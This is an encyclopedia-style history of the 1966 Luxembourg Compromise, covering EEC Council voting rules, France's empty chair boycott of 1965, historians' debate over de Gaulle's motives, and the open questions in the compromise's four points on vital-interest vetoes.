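# The Luxembourg Compromise and vital-interest vetoes in European integration

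## How the European Economic Community voted before 1965

The Luxembourg Compromise is a short statement on majority voting that the six governments of the European Economic Community adopted in Luxembourg on 29 January 1966. It ended a seven-month French boycott of the Council, where the governments made joint decisions. The six agreed that when a decision touched "very important interests" of one of them, they would try to find a solution that all could accept, but they recorded that they disagreed about what should happen if they failed. The statement changed no law, but for years afterwards governments often declined to outvote one that claimed such an interest was at stake. Understanding what they were giving up requires knowing the voting rules of 1957 and a change to those rules due on 1 January 1966.

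### Who proposed and who decided

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the Community with the Treaty of Rome, signed on 25 March 1957 and in force from 1 January 1958. Its central project was a common market, with no customs duties or import quotas among the six, a single tariff on imports from other countries, and common policies for farming, transport and foreign trade.

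The Commission and the Council made most of the Community's law. The Commission had nine members, whom the governments appointed by common agreement for four-year terms. No country could have more than two, and the treaty forbade members to take instructions from any government. The Council had one minister from each government. The governments chaired it in turn for six months each, and the government in the chair, known as the Presidency, in practice chose whether to call a vote. The Assembly, the forerunner of today's European Parliament, consisted of delegates from the national parliaments. It gave opinions on proposals and could dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority, but it had no vote on laws. A Court of Justice heard disputes over the treaty.

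In most cases the Council could act only on a proposal from the Commission. Deniau (1984) explained in *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities* that the ministers could adopt such a proposal by majority where the treaty allowed it, but could change it only by unanimous vote. If the Commission proposed a wheat price and five of the six governments wanted a lower one, the five could not change the figure over the sixth's objection. They could reject the proposal, or persuade either the sixth government or the Commission, which could revise its proposal until the Council acted.

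The most likely purpose of this rule was to protect the minority. Without it, a majority could take a balanced proposal, remove whatever favoured the losing side and adopt the rest. The rule also gave the Commission considerable power, which grew as majority voting spread. While every government had a veto, any of them could block an unwelcome proposal. Once a majority was enough, a government on the losing side could neither block the text nor amend it. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, objected to this at a press conference in September 1965. He complained that ministers would have to take or leave the Commission's proposals as they stood, unless by a miracle all six agreed on an amendment. The transcript is in *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle (9 September 1965)* (2012), from CVCE, an online archive on European integration.

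### The voting rules and their arithmetic

The full treaty, available in English from the UN intellectual property agency WIPO as *Articles 85 and 86 of the EEC Treaty*, contains three ways of voting. The default under Article 148 was a simple majority of members, which meant four of the six governments, but so many other articles required a different method that the default covered little of importance.

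Under unanimity, one vote against defeated a proposal, but a government with doubts could abstain and let the others go ahead. Deniau points out that a government's absence, unlike an abstention, could hold up a unanimous decision.

A qualified majority requires more votes than a simple majority. In the Community of six it meant 12 votes out of 17, or about 71 per cent. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Deniau describes such weighting as an attempt to reconcile the legal equality of states with their very unequal populations. Because a proposal needed 12 votes in favour to pass under this rule, abstaining had the same effect as voting against it. Today's European Union counts states and their populations instead of weighted votes.

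A blocking minority is a group of states with just enough votes to prevent a qualified majority. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass, so six votes were enough to block it.

| States withholding their votes | Votes withheld | Votes left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 13 | Passes |
| France and Luxembourg | 5 | 12 | Passes |
| Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg | 5 | 12 | Passes |
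| France and Belgium, or France and the Netherlands | 6 | 11 | Fails |
| France and Germany | 8 | 9 | Fails |

Replacing France with Germany or Italy in any of these rows gives the same result. No state could block alone. A large state could block with Belgium, the Netherlands or another large state, but not with Luxembourg alone.

Luxembourg's weakness was an accident of how the votes were allotted. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so any combination of them had an even total. That total was either already enough to reach the threshold of 12, or it was 10 or less and Luxembourg's single vote could not make up the difference. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) uses Luxembourg in the early Council as an example of a member with a vote but no voting power.

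*Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) lists the four smallest groups that could carry a proposal: the three large states together, or any two of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Only one of these groups excludes France, so outvoting the French required Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all to vote the same way.

All this applied where the treaty required a Commission proposal. In other cases, a qualified majority needed 12 votes from at least four states, and *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that this extra condition changed the states' voting power. The three large states had 12 votes between them but now needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. The three small states could also block a decision by voting together. The treaty's drafters apparently trusted the Commission to protect small countries when it wrote the proposal,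 and added the four-state condition to protect them when it did not.

### What was to change on 1 January 1966

The six member states gave themselves twelve years to build the common market, in three stages of four years. Before they could move from the first stage to the second, the Council had to find unanimously that they had in substance met the first stage's objectives. A single government could delay the move by a year, and then by a second year. After six years a qualified majority was enough, and its decision could be appealed to an arbitration board.

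The third stage was to begin automatically, and the Council could postpone it only by a unanimous vote on a proposal from the Commission. A single government could hold up the second stage for two years, but it needed the agreement of all the others to delay the third. The second stage began in January 1962, so the third was due on 1 January 1966.

Several articles tied their voting rule to that date. From then on the Council was to decide by qualified majority on:

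- regulations and other measures for the common agricultural policy, including prices;
- most of the common transport policy;
- the freeing of capital movements;
- tariff negotiations and trade agreements with other countries, and the harmonising of export aid;
- some leftovers, such as tariff rates on products the six had failed to settle by negotiation, and administrative rules on the treatment of foreign nationals.

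The treaty allowed qualified majority voting on some matters before 1 January 1966, the date that accounts of the period often give for its planned start. Qualified majorities had applied from the outset to matters such as rules against discrimination by nationality, and since the end of the first stage to much of the work on free establishment of businesses and free supply of services. The matters due to be added in 1966 carried more political weight. Van Middelaar (2008), in *Spanning the River*, picks out grain prices, trade accords and capital movements as the vital items.

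Many decisions still required unanimity after that date. In WIPO's text of the treaty, these include indirect taxes, the general harmonisation of national laws, social security for migrant workers, and transport measures that might seriously harm living standards or employment in a region. The admission of new members also required unanimity. In June 1982 Douglas Hurd, a British Foreign Office minister, gave Parliament a list of the treaty's unanimity provisions with 28 entries (Hansard, 1982). De Gaulle therefore overstated the treaty's reach when he said in September 1965 that majority voting would let the other members impose decisions on France in any economic matter.

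Both sides had made their views on majority voting known well before the date approached. Walter Hallstein, the German president of the Commission, told an American audience in April 1962 that majority voting was becoming the norm in the Council and that unanimity was for exceptional cases. A month later, de Gaulle told the press that no foreign majority could compel an unwilling nation. According to van Middelaar, he had also asked a minister to study how France might deactivate the treaty's federal potential. The resulting memorandum leaked through a secretary's carelessness, and a Belgian newspaper published it in February 1963. Deschamps, in *More than ‘honest brokers’?*, quotes Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, on the division: "Some fear a vote, others fear a veto".

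### Legal vetoes, informal vetoes and consensus

The word "veto" has two meanings in this history. A legal veto comes from the voting rule. Where the treaty required unanimity, any government could defeat a proposal by voting no, and it did not have to give a reason. De Gaulle had this kind of right when he refused British membership in January 1963, since a new member could join only with the consent of all six existing members.

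An informal veto exists where the rules allow a majority to decide but the majority holds back. The objecting government has no right to stop the decision. It depends on the Presidency not calling a vote, or on enough other governments refusing to support the proposal if a vote is called. They may hold back out of courtesy, fear of what the objector will do next, or because they expect to want the same favour some day. Such a veto lasts only as long as they are willing to honour it, and it leaves few traces. Hurd told Parliament in the same 1982 answer that he could not clearly separate the occasions when a government had formally invoked the Luxembourg Compromise from those when the Council had tacitly applied it.

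Unanimity is a legal threshold, whereas consensus means adopting a text without a vote because no member objects strongly enough to ask for one or to oppose the text. Consensus can happen under any voting rule, but the rule still affects the bargaining. A government that can lawfully block a proposal can hold out for more, but one that can be outvoted has a reason to settle while it still has something to trade. Deniau reports the general view that the risk of a majority decision had, paradoxically, made unanimous agreement easier to reach. Political scientists use the term "shadow of the vote" for the pressure to compromise that comes from knowing a majority vote could be called, even if none is.

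### The common agricultural policy and the French fear

France cared more about farming than about any other subject due to move to majority voting. CVCE's *The common agricultural policy* (1997) lists the treaty's aims for a common agricultural policy: higher productivity, a fair standard of living for farmers, stable markets, secure supplies and reasonable prices for consumers. The treaty left the methods open. In January 1962, Germond recounts, the six settled on a single market for farm goods, preference for the Community's own produce over imports, and joint financing. The Council set common prices, and levies on imports kept cheaper foreign food from undercutting them. When supply exceeded demand at the set price, public agencies bought and stored the surplus, or the Community paid exporters to sell it abroad. The six created a common fund on 14 January 1962 to meet the cost, and CVCE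 (1997) explains that all the members therefore shared the expense wherever it arose.

France was among the Community's main producers and exporters of food, and Germond judges that it had the most to gain. Common prices gave French farmers a protected market of six countries, and under joint financing German and Italian taxpayers helped pay for French surpluses. De Gaulle called the inclusion of agriculture an absolute condition of French membership. He argued that without it, France would bear the heavy cost of supporting its farmers alone while its industry faced open competition from its neighbours.

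CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* describes the resulting fear that a coalition of the other members might use a majority vote to challenge a policy that France had persuaded them to accept only with great difficulty. In September 1965, de Gaulle similarly warned that whatever France seemed to have gained in agriculture could be put at stake again at any moment.

On the vote weights alone, the risk of France being outvoted on farm policy looks modest. France would lose only if Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all voted against it, and then only on a text that the Commission was prepared to put forward. One reliable ally other than Luxembourg would therefore be enough to prevent a defeat. Majority voting would also have removed the other governments' vetoes, including any that blocked farm prices France wanted.

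The loss of bargaining power was more serious. The move to the second stage in January 1962 had required every government's agreement. By de Gaulle's own account, France agreed only after the others had committed themselves to settling the farm question, above all its financing, on stated terms and to a timetable. France had used a veto over one decision to get its way on another. The treaty gave it no such opportunity in 1966, because the third stage would begin whether or not France agreed. France would then lose its legal veto over farm policy and could have a veto there only if the other five governments granted one.

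## The empty chair crisis, March 1965 to January 1966

The crisis began when the six governments had to replace their arrangement for sharing the cost of the common agricultural policy, which expired on 30 June 1965. France wanted a settlement lasting several years so that it would not have to bargain annually for money to dispose of its farm surpluses. The Commission, which had to make the proposal, presented it on 31 March 1965 with two others attached.

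### The Commission's package

According to the historian Bajon, scholars widely accept that these three proposals triggered the crisis. The first set out how the Community would pay for farm policy from 1965 to 1970. The second would give the Community revenue of its own, mainly from import duties. According to CVCE's summary, these "own resources" would gradually replace the member states' contributions. The third would give a larger role in the budget to the Assembly, which had called itself the European Parliament since 1962.

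The second and third proposals were linked. While governments funded the Community from national budgets, national parliaments had some control over the money. They would lose that control once import duties went straight to Brussels, and no elected body would have any unless the European Parliament gained some. The Dutch parliament insisted that the European Parliament be given this control, and Deschamps counts that demand among the causes of the crisis.

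The Commission linked its other proposals to farm finance for tactical reasons. Its president, Hallstein, reckoned that France wanted the farm money badly enough to accept the rest. De Gaulle faced an election in December 1965, the first direct presidential vote under France's revised constitution, and a quarrel that endangered the farm policy would cost him support in the countryside, as it did. Hallstein also expected the other five governments to back the Commission, but they did not.

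De Gaulle saw the bargain at once and resented it. At a cabinet meeting on 14 April he called the Commission "a spider seeking to trap France in its net". The French also complained that the Commission had not consulted the member states beforehand and that the European Parliament had seen the proposals before the Council did (Huntley, *Negotiating the Common Agricultural Policy*, 2022). The package came ahead of the move to majority voting, due on 1 January 1966. CVCE's *The 'empty chair' policy* (1997) says France regarded that change as an unacceptable renunciation of sovereignty.

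Even governments that sympathised with the Commission thought it had blundered. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, agreed with the substance of the proposals but objected to how the Commission had made them public. Luxembourg's government complained that Hallstein had tied funding for the farm policy, which the six had already promised, to ideas that everyone knew were controversial.

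### The breakdown of 30 June

Much of the bargaining that spring took place between France and West Germany. West Germany expected to pay more into the farm fund than it would receive. Its foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, would make no long-term concession on farming unless France cooperated elsewhere, above all in the Kennedy Round, the world trade negotiations in Geneva. According to Huntley, the two governments reached an understanding shortly before the Council met. West Germany would help to limit the European Parliament's new powers and delay the transfer of import duties to the Community, while France would not insist on finishing the farm budget at that meeting and might accept an agreement for one year instead of five.

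The Council met in Brussels on 30 June with Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, in the chair. When earlier farm negotiations had overrun, the ministers had "stopped the clock", carrying on as if the deadline had not passed. This time Couve de Murville noted during the night that the Council had failed to agree by the deadline, and closed the session. He let the others know that he would not take his seat again until France was satisfied. On 6 July Jean-Marc Boegner, France's permanent representative to the Community, returned to Paris.

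The Germans concluded that de Gaulle had ordered his minister to declare the talks a failure, and the circumstances support this conclusion. On the eve of the meeting, members of the French cabinet believed that the other governments were close to accepting France's farm terms. Almost every government had turned against the Commission's institutional proposals, and de Gaulle had already rejected a compromise that would have given him the farm arrangements without the institutional changes. France and Germany still differed on finance, but a government intent on settling the difference would have kept negotiating past the deadline.

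### What stopped and what carried on

French ministers stayed away from the Councils of the Economic Community, the Coal and Steel Community and Euratom. French diplomats also boycotted meetings on new policies, such as tax harmonisation, but still attended committees on existing business, including the farm policy, the Kennedy Round and the association of Greece and Turkey with the Community. Boegner's deputy remained in Brussels and handled essential matters in writing. The French government even budgeted for the next cut in tariffs among the six, which took effect on schedule.

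The boycott therefore delayed whatever the other governments wanted to do next but left most of what France already had intact. The main exception was farm finance, which remained unsettled throughout the boycott.

Under the voting rules, an absent government could hold up most important decisions on farming, trade and transport until the end of 1965. From 1 January 1966, the other five governments could formally legislate for the farm policy without France if they voted together. If France wanted to bargain over the voting rule, it had good reason to do so before the five could use it.

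Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, cite a finding from Ovádek's book *Contested Competences in the European Union* that the Community adopted significantly fewer laws during the boycott, but that adoption rates show no obvious lasting effect after 1965. These counts give a minor customs measure the same weight as a five-year farm budget, so they reveal little about the importance of what the Council put off. But they make it hard to argue that the boycott itself did lasting damage to the Community's capacity to pass laws.

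### How the five held together

The other five governments agreed that the treaty should stand but disagreed about how to treat France. West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the Council to work as normal. Belgium and Luxembourg wanted above all to bring France back, and they feared that any decision made without it would make that harder. On 7 July their representatives in effect proposed postponing the permanent representatives' meeting. The other three refused, but Belgium and Luxembourg made clear that they wanted no agreement among the five, so the meeting decided nothing. The Council meeting of 26 July, the first without France, also decided nothing.

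Belgium had particular reasons for caution. Its industry depended on the common market, Brussels hosted the Community's institutions, and many of its French-speaking voters had some sympathy for the French case. Spaak was also weak at home, since his government had lost ground in the May elections and a new one took office only on 27 July. He accepted that the five might reach a technical agreement among themselves but wanted them to make no further commitment, and the Belgians insisted on keeping the French informed. In Luxembourg, Werner told his representative to treat meetings of the five as strictly unofficial.

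De Gaulle's press conference of 9 September made this patience harder to sustain. Until then governments could still treat the quarrel as one about farm money that a better financial offer might settle. Now he attacked the Commission and majority voting directly, and said that errors in the treaties had made the crisis inevitable. Pierre Pescatore, the senior official in Luxembourg's foreign ministry, wondered whether enough trust remained to keep the Community going. His government believed that the breach would be total if the five refused the French claims, and that the common market would fail if they accepted them. He also noticed that France had made no diplomatic proposal and had stated its aims only in public speeches, which left it free to change them.

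Spaak tried to break the deadlock with a plan that he announced to the Belgian cabinet on 16 September. The five would first agree among themselves on the principles of a settlement. The Council would then hold a special meeting without the Commission, something its rules of procedure allowed but it rarely did. The plan made a concession to French feeling about the Commission without changing the Commission's powers. The Dutch disliked the idea of discussing farm policy without the Commission, and Luxembourg was annoyed that Spaak had consulted it only after making the plan public.

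The five nevertheless adopted the core of the plan on 25 and 26 October. According to CVCE's *The empty chair crisis*, their statement reaffirmed that integration should continue with due regard to the treaties and the institutions, and invited France to take its seat again. The proposed meeting would be for governments only, and the invitation set no deadline. The five also reached a secret agreement, more explicit than the public statement, to defend the treaty's basic provisions. They let it be known that they might approach Britain, whose membership de Gaulle had vetoed in 1963, if the boycott continued.

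Some Belgian officials publicly advocated a Community of five. Spaak said more than once that it was not out of the question, and asked his staff what would happen if France left, since the treaties had no provision for withdrawal. Deschamps judges that this was a threat the Belgians hoped never to carry out. Pescatore disliked the prospect because it would leave Italy and the three small countries to face an ever stronger Germany without France.

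### The election and the January demands

In November France agreed to attend an extraordinary Council in Luxembourg, which was to take over the Presidency on 1 January. Deschamps attributes the decision to the risks of prolonged isolation and its effects on the French economy.

The French presidential election took place during the crisis. The main farmers' federation, which normally kept out of party politics, advised its members to vote against de Gaulle. He took 44 per cent in the first round, well short of the majority he had expected, and had to face François Mitterrand in a run-off. A little-known pro-European centrist won more than 15 per cent and did particularly well in rural areas. De Gaulle was so dejected that he thought of resigning, but he won the second round. Afterwards he admitted to his ministers that he had misjudged the campaign and that the quarrel over the Common Market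 had alarmed farmers. He soon made Edgar Faure agriculture minister, with the task of winning back "a million-and-a-half rural votes".

In November, before anyone voted, France had already agreed to a meeting, so the farmers probably did not force it to return to negotiations. The election better explains why France settled so quickly and for so little once the talks began.

The foreign ministers met in Luxembourg on 17 and 18 January 1966. France's main demand was that any government be able to block a majority vote when its vital interests were at stake, and judge for itself what those interests were. Ten further demands, which became known as the Decalogue, aimed to limit the Commission's authority. France wanted the Commission to show its proposals to governments before publishing them, write less detailed directives, give up its independent dealings with foreign countries and stop criticising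 member states in public. The French also brought a timetable for the decisions that would follow a settlement.

In October the French government had called for a general revision of the Community's procedures. It now proposed no treaty amendment, and the five would not have accepted one. They were willing to discuss the Commission's conduct, and Spaak even offered an eleventh point. On voting, he suggested that the Council try three times to reach unanimity before a majority could decide. France refused because the procedure still ended in a vote. The ministers adjourned, and when they resumed on 28 January, they found a way to end the boycott without resolving the disagreement over voting.

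### Farm income or the voting rule

Historians agree on most of these events but not on why de Gaulle brought about the crisis. Moravcsik, an American political scientist, holds that commercial interests were a "predominant and sufficient" motive for de Gaulle's policy on European integration. Others think he was defending French sovereignty against majority voting and an ambitious Commission.

The argument that de Gaulle acted to protect farm income rests heavily on notes that Alain Peyrefitte, his information minister, kept of their conversations. In private, as in his September press conference, de Gaulle repeatedly expressed the fear that France would lose its farm gains to a majority vote. He wanted a French veto over votes on farm finance, world trade negotiations and any wider free trade area. In July he predicted that within a year the German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, would use a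 majority vote to reopen the whole farm policy, and that France would be unable to stop him. If that was his reasoning, he opposed majority voting because it might hurt French wheat and beef producers. In December 1957, before de Gaulle returned to power, French officials began studying how to keep the veto beyond 1966, which suggests that the policy owed less to his personal beliefs than his speeches imply.

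Piers Ludlow, a British historian, emphasized money even more in a 1999 article. In his account, the talks failed because France wanted a farm budget for five years, while the Germans and the Dutch offered one or two. This fits poorly with the understanding Huntley describes, in which the French government had hinted before the meeting that one year might be enough.

On the other side, the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986* gives the traditional reading, in which de Gaulle, who believed in cooperation among sovereign states, started the crisis to protect French sovereignty against the federal ideology of the Community's institutions. Huntley concludes that ending majority voting was his priority because he stated that aim so often, to colleagues and in public. This repetition is evidence of his aim but does not settle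 whether sovereignty was his motive, since he could have wanted to end majority voting in order to protect farm prices.

The timing of the walkout is better evidence of de Gaulle's motives. If he had mainly wanted the farm money, 30 June was an odd moment to leave, because a deal was close and the Commission's other proposals had almost no chance of being adopted. He admitted in July that the boycott might endanger the financial settlement, though he thought it might also improve the terms. A study he had commissioned in January 1965 found that majority voting was unlikely to harm any vital French interest.

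Vanke (2000), in *Reconstructing De Gaulle*, a reply to Moravcsik, adds two arguments. The first is that de Gaulle ended the boycott once the six had dealt with the institutional question, several months before they settled farm finance. The second is that a president who took orders from pressure groups would have accepted the trading preferences on offer and avoided a crisis that lost him farmers' votes. Moravcsik would reply to the first that France returned on the explicit condition of rapid progress on farm finance. The second is stronger against his general theory, in which organised producers drive policy, than against the claim that de Gaulle was protecting agriculture, because de Gaulle may have thought he understood farmers' interests better than they did. Vanke anticipates that defence and replies that it makes de Gaulle a free agent rather than the servant of a lobby.

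Moravcsik and Vanke are closer on this episode than on the rest of de Gaulle's European policy. Vanke accepts that de Gaulle had farm preferences and finance in mind when he sought a veto, but disputes their purpose. He argues that de Gaulle wanted farm exports to relieve French industry of the cost of supporting agriculture so that it could keep pace with West Germany's, and that the ultimate goal was France's standing among the powers. Milward (2000), in *A Comment on the Article by Andrew Moravcsik*, entirely agrees with Moravcsik about the empty chair, but notes that scholars of de Gaulle's foreign policy had almost unanimously rejected Moravcsik's wider interpretation. Moravcsik, who is hardly a neutral judge of the matter, later wrote in *The New Revisionism* that most scholars of de Gaulle's European policy had come round to the economic view.

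A veto over farm votes would both protect farm income and limit supranational institutions, so much of the evidence fits either explanation of the crisis. At the start, the voting rule and the Commission's powers seem to have mattered more to de Gaulle, since concern for farm income alone does not explain why he walked away from a farm deal that was nearly done. But hostility to supranational institutions does not explain why he then settled for so little. He had talked in private of taking away the Commission's sole right to make proposals, abolishing majority voting and dismissing the commissioners. By January he had dropped most of these aims, though he never offered the farm policy as a concession.

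### Could France have left?

A boycott puts pressure on other members partly because they fear that the absent state will not come back. The implied threat to leave gives a government power only if the others believe it could withstand the consequences of leaving.

France had succeeded with such a threat less than a year before. In October 1964 it announced that it would stop taking part in the Community unless the six agreed on a common price for cereals. Erhard had told Dutch leaders that accepting one before the 1965 election would be political suicide, but he gave way. De Gaulle seems to have meant the threat. In 1963 he had told Peyrefitte that France had lived for centuries without the common market and could do so again, and in 1966 he took France out of NATO's military command.

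In 1965 the evidence suggested that France would stay in the Community. French diplomats never hinted at full withdrawal and privately assured their counterparts that France saw no alternative to membership. No evidence has emerged that the French government made plans to leave. Ludlow found that the German and Italian governments were readier to stand up to France that year because they no longer believed it would leave. Erhard thought the threat was a bluff, since no country gained more from the Community than France. In a 1967 book on the crisis, the American writer John Newhouse called its outcome a "tactical retreat" for de Gaulle.

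Moravcsik's explanation for the difference is persuasive, whatever one thinks of his view of the motives. Without a common farm policy, membership offered France too little, so it could credibly threaten to leave if the others refused to create one. By 1965 the policy was nearly complete, and leaving over the voting rule would have meant giving up the protected markets and shared financing that the rule was supposed to endanger. France's threat to leave therefore became less credible as it gained more from the Community.

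France's partners also had much to lose. West Germany needed the Community as a market for its industry and a source of political standing after the war, and de Gaulle believed that Bonn would eventually make sacrifices to preserve it. Spaak could not imagine European integration going ahead without France. Vanke argues that de Gaulle guessed correctly, because the five valued French membership too much to give it up for majority voting.

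A permanent break would have hurt both sides, but France could withstand a long delay better than a departure. It could leave its chair empty for months while existing policies continued. The five had no easy response until they were ready to govern the Community without France or to invite Britain in, but by the autumn they were close to deciding to resume normal Council business. That prospect limited how long the boycott could last and helps explain why France came back without a change to the treaty.

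The other governments could easily grant what France still wanted in January, so long as it remained informal. Several of them had their own doubts about majority voting. The Germans and Italians did not want it for agriculture, nor the Dutch for transport. West Germany had already claimed a veto in April 1964, when it declared that the Council could change cereal prices only by unanimous vote. The other governments let the declaration stand.

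## What the January 1966 text said and left open

The six foreign ministers finished in Luxembourg shortly after midnight on 30 January 1966. They produced a statement on majority voting, a list of farm decisions that they would take only by common consent, and seven points on relations between the Council and the Commission. The EEC Council's *Final Communiqué of the extraordinary session of the Council* (1966) contains all three. The Luxembourg Compromise proper is the statement on voting, which has four numbered points and about 150 words in English.

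### The four points on voting

The first point covers cases where the Council could decide by majority on a Commission proposal and "very important interests" of one or more members are at stake. All six governments agreed that the ministers would then try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that all of them could adopt and that respected both their own interests and the Community's, but they did not promise to succeed. During the talks, Couve de Murville, speaking for France, had referred to "vital" interests, and Spaak had drafted a text that referred to an "essential" interest. Taken literally, "very important" is the easiest of the three tests to meet.

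The second point gives the view of the French delegation alone. The delegation held that when very important interests are at stake, ministers must continue the discussion until they agree unanimously. The text does not use the word "veto", but this requirement would let any government block a decision by withholding its agreement.

In the third point, the six noted that they disagreed about what to do if they failed to reach complete agreement. The second point had already given the French answer, but the ministers did not write down the answer of the other five. *Circular from the German Foreign Minister on the Luxembourg Compromise* (Lahr, 1966), which the German foreign ministry issued two days later, sets out their position. Rolf Lahr, the ministry's state secretary, explained that the five would try to satisfy everyone, but that the Council should vote if this had not worked within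 a reasonable period.

The fourth point ended the boycott. The six considered that their disagreement did not prevent the Community from resuming work "in accordance with the normal procedure". Some commentators read this phrase as a French admission that staying away had been abnormal. Van Middelaar finds that reading too preachy and thinks the phrase refers to the five, who had kept the Council going in an unusual way.

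### How the ministers reached the wording

Werner chaired both meetings. *Deliberations of the Luxembourg Extraordinary Council (Luxembourg, 25 January 1966)* (Pescatore, 1966), the Luxembourg record of the first meeting, gives the wording France originally wanted, under which the Council would not use its option to decide by majority if any member state asked it not to. Couve de Murville argued that the treaty allowed majority votes without requiring them, and the other delegations objected fiercely. Emilio Colombo, the head of the Italian delegation, pointed out that under the French formula one government's subjective declaration could block a decision, even on a minor matter.

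Colombo offered unanimity in two narrower cases, which were changes to decisions the Council had taken unanimously before 1966 and decisions it should have taken unanimously by then but had not. The first would have addressed de Gaulle's stated fear that a majority might take back what France had won for its farmers. But Schröder, the German minister, and Joseph Luns, the Dutch minister, thought it would be very hard to apply, and the final text omits it. The second appears there as the list of farm decisions.

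Werner drafted the text with Albert Borschette, a Luxembourg ambassador, and Christian Calmes, the secretary-general of the Council. According to CVCE, they kept a draft, the "Luxembourg document", and revised it as the five agreed on each wording. Two pairs of ministers worked on the adjustments, first Schröder and Luns, then Colombo and Spaak.

When the ministers met again on 28 January, Couve de Murville brought a softer proposal. Émile Noël, the Commission's executive secretary, described it that day in a secret note to the commissioners, who were not allowed into the meeting (Noël, 1966, *Note from the European Commission concerning the Luxembourg Extraordinary Council*). The six would declare that they all aimed for a unanimous decision whenever a vital interest arose, and they would deal with any difficulty when it came up. Luns and Spaak asked what France would do if one did. Couve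 de Murville replied that unanimity still seemed the only conceivable solution. His proposal and his answer closely resemble the first two points of the final text.

Werner (1991) recalled in *Pierre Werner, Luxembourg and European meanderings* that there were seven or eight proposals by the following afternoon. The five refused to give up the treaty's voting rules or to promise to keep negotiating until everyone agreed. Spaak and Luns suggested that the ministers simply announce their difference of opinion, in words that would let the Community get back to work. The French also made a small concession by dropping the words "to avoid serious difficulties", which they had wanted to put before the duty to agree. After seven months of boycott, the phrase would have read as a threat.

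### The farm decisions reserved for common consent

On one group of subjects the six did agree to unanimity. They would decide by common consent on:

- the regulation on farm finance;
- the extension of the market rules for fruit and vegetables;
- the market regulations for sugar and for oils and fats;
- common prices for milk, beef and veal, rice, sugar, olive oil and oilseeds.

The Council had been discussing every question on the list before 1 July 1965, so the list left future farm policy to the general statement. It also left the industrial side of the Kennedy Round to that statement, as Werner confirmed to reporters.

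Germany asked for this clause, according to Noël's note of 30 January. Although it was defending majority voting, Germany was a net payer into the farm fund and wanted something in return. Lahr stressed that Germany could still make its approval of farm finance depend on progress elsewhere, such as the Kennedy Round and tax harmonisation. Unanimity on farm finance meant it could do so without first finding allies.

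### Legal status

The statement did not amend the Treaty of Rome. France had dropped the idea of an amendment because some of the other member states had said that their parliaments would reject one. Spaak also objected to changing the treaty through an agreement among ministers, which would have bypassed those parliaments. Werner told the press that the texts were declarations of political intent, and according to Noël's note, he insisted that they were not Council decisions.

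The British government took the same view after joining the Community. In a written answer, Roy Hattersley, a Foreign Office minister, called the compromise a "practical understanding" that did not formally modify any treaty article (Hansard, 1974). Asked which article gave the compromise its legality, another minister, Malcolm Rifkind, replied that it recorded the positions of the member states and was "not a legal document" (Hansard, 1982).

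A majority could therefore still lawfully outvote a government that claimed a vital interest, and that government could not have relied on the compromise in court. Van Middelaar quotes a senior Dutch official who described the outcome as five partners establishing "that the sixth would violate the treaty".

### The three gaps

The text does not define a very important interest. Couve de Murville had said it was not feasible to list the cases in which the Council should avoid a vote, and the others produced no criteria either. Van Middelaar defends the omission, arguing that fixed criteria would have prevented the political bargaining the compromise was meant to allow.

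The text also names no one to judge whether a vital interest is at stake. CVCE interprets this omission as leaving the decision to the state that makes the claim. France certainly saw it that way, but the four points do not include such a rule, and the five could equally have concluded that other governments were free to disbelieve a claim. The six knew how to provide for a referee, since they had set up an arbitration board in the treaty for disputes over the move to the second stage of the common market.

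Lastly, the ministers set no time limit. Spaak's plan for three attempts, which France had refused, would have set one. Both sides could accept the phrase "within a reasonable time". The five took it to mean that the time would run out. Van Middelaar suggests that the French apparently considered a period reasonable only if it was long enough to reach unanimity.

Filling any of these gaps would have reopened the argument. If the text had provided for an independent judge or a deadline, a government could have been outvoted, which France would not accept. If it had let each government judge its own interests and let talks continue indefinitely, the other five would have conceded the veto.

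### One price proposal under each reading

Suppose the Commission proposes to cut the common wheat price by 5 per cent. Wheat was not on the reserved list, so the general statement applies. Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands support the cut and have exactly the 12 votes they need. Luxembourg is undecided. France opposes the cut and declares that very important interests are at stake.

| Rule or practice | What France needs to stop the cut | When the others can vote |
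|---|---|---|
| The treaty alone | The support of one government other than Luxembourg | At once |
| The reading of the five | The same, though its claim buys time | After a reasonable time spent looking for agreement |
| The French reading | Its own claim | Only once France accepts the proposal |
| The later consensus practice | An objection, often without any claim of vital interest | Rarely, since the Presidency does not usually call a vote |

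On the French reading, any member could hold up a decision for as long as it liked. Even Luxembourg, whose single vote could never change a result under the treaty's voting weights, could block a decision on the wheat price.

On the five's reading, France gets a delay and has a reason to negotiate during it. The Commission might offer to reduce the cut to 3 per cent, and France would be wise to accept, because the other governments can still pass the full 5 per cent if the talks fail. This pressure to compromise, known as the shadow of the vote, disappears on the French reading, because France can turn down 3 per cent and keep the old price.

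The five's reading also has a practical weakness. The Council Presidency must decide when the reasonable time is over, so when France holds the chair, the others may have to wait for the next government's turn. Even after a vote, the French authorities would have to apply the new price. If France had refused, the five could have taken it to the Court of Justice. Robert Marjolin, a French vice-president of the Commission at the time, wrote in his memoirs that this was "conceivable, but absurd", because the Community would have blown up. Couve de Murville made a similar point about Germany, asking who would face the angry German farmers if the others set a grain price against Germany's will.

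Governments later decided by consensus, so the question of what happens after a vote seldom arose. They kept talking until nobody objected, sometimes over minor matters that could hardly involve very important interests.

### The points on the Commission

The ministers reduced the ten French demands about the Commission to seven points. At Werner's suggestion, they set aside the demands on delegated powers and detailed directives because these mainly concerned how the Council used its own responsibilities. The seven points also omitted the demand that commissioners stay neutral in public about member governments' policies. Germany had wanted to leave that subject to a conversation between the president of the Council and the president of the future single Commission, which was to replace the separate executives of the three Communities.

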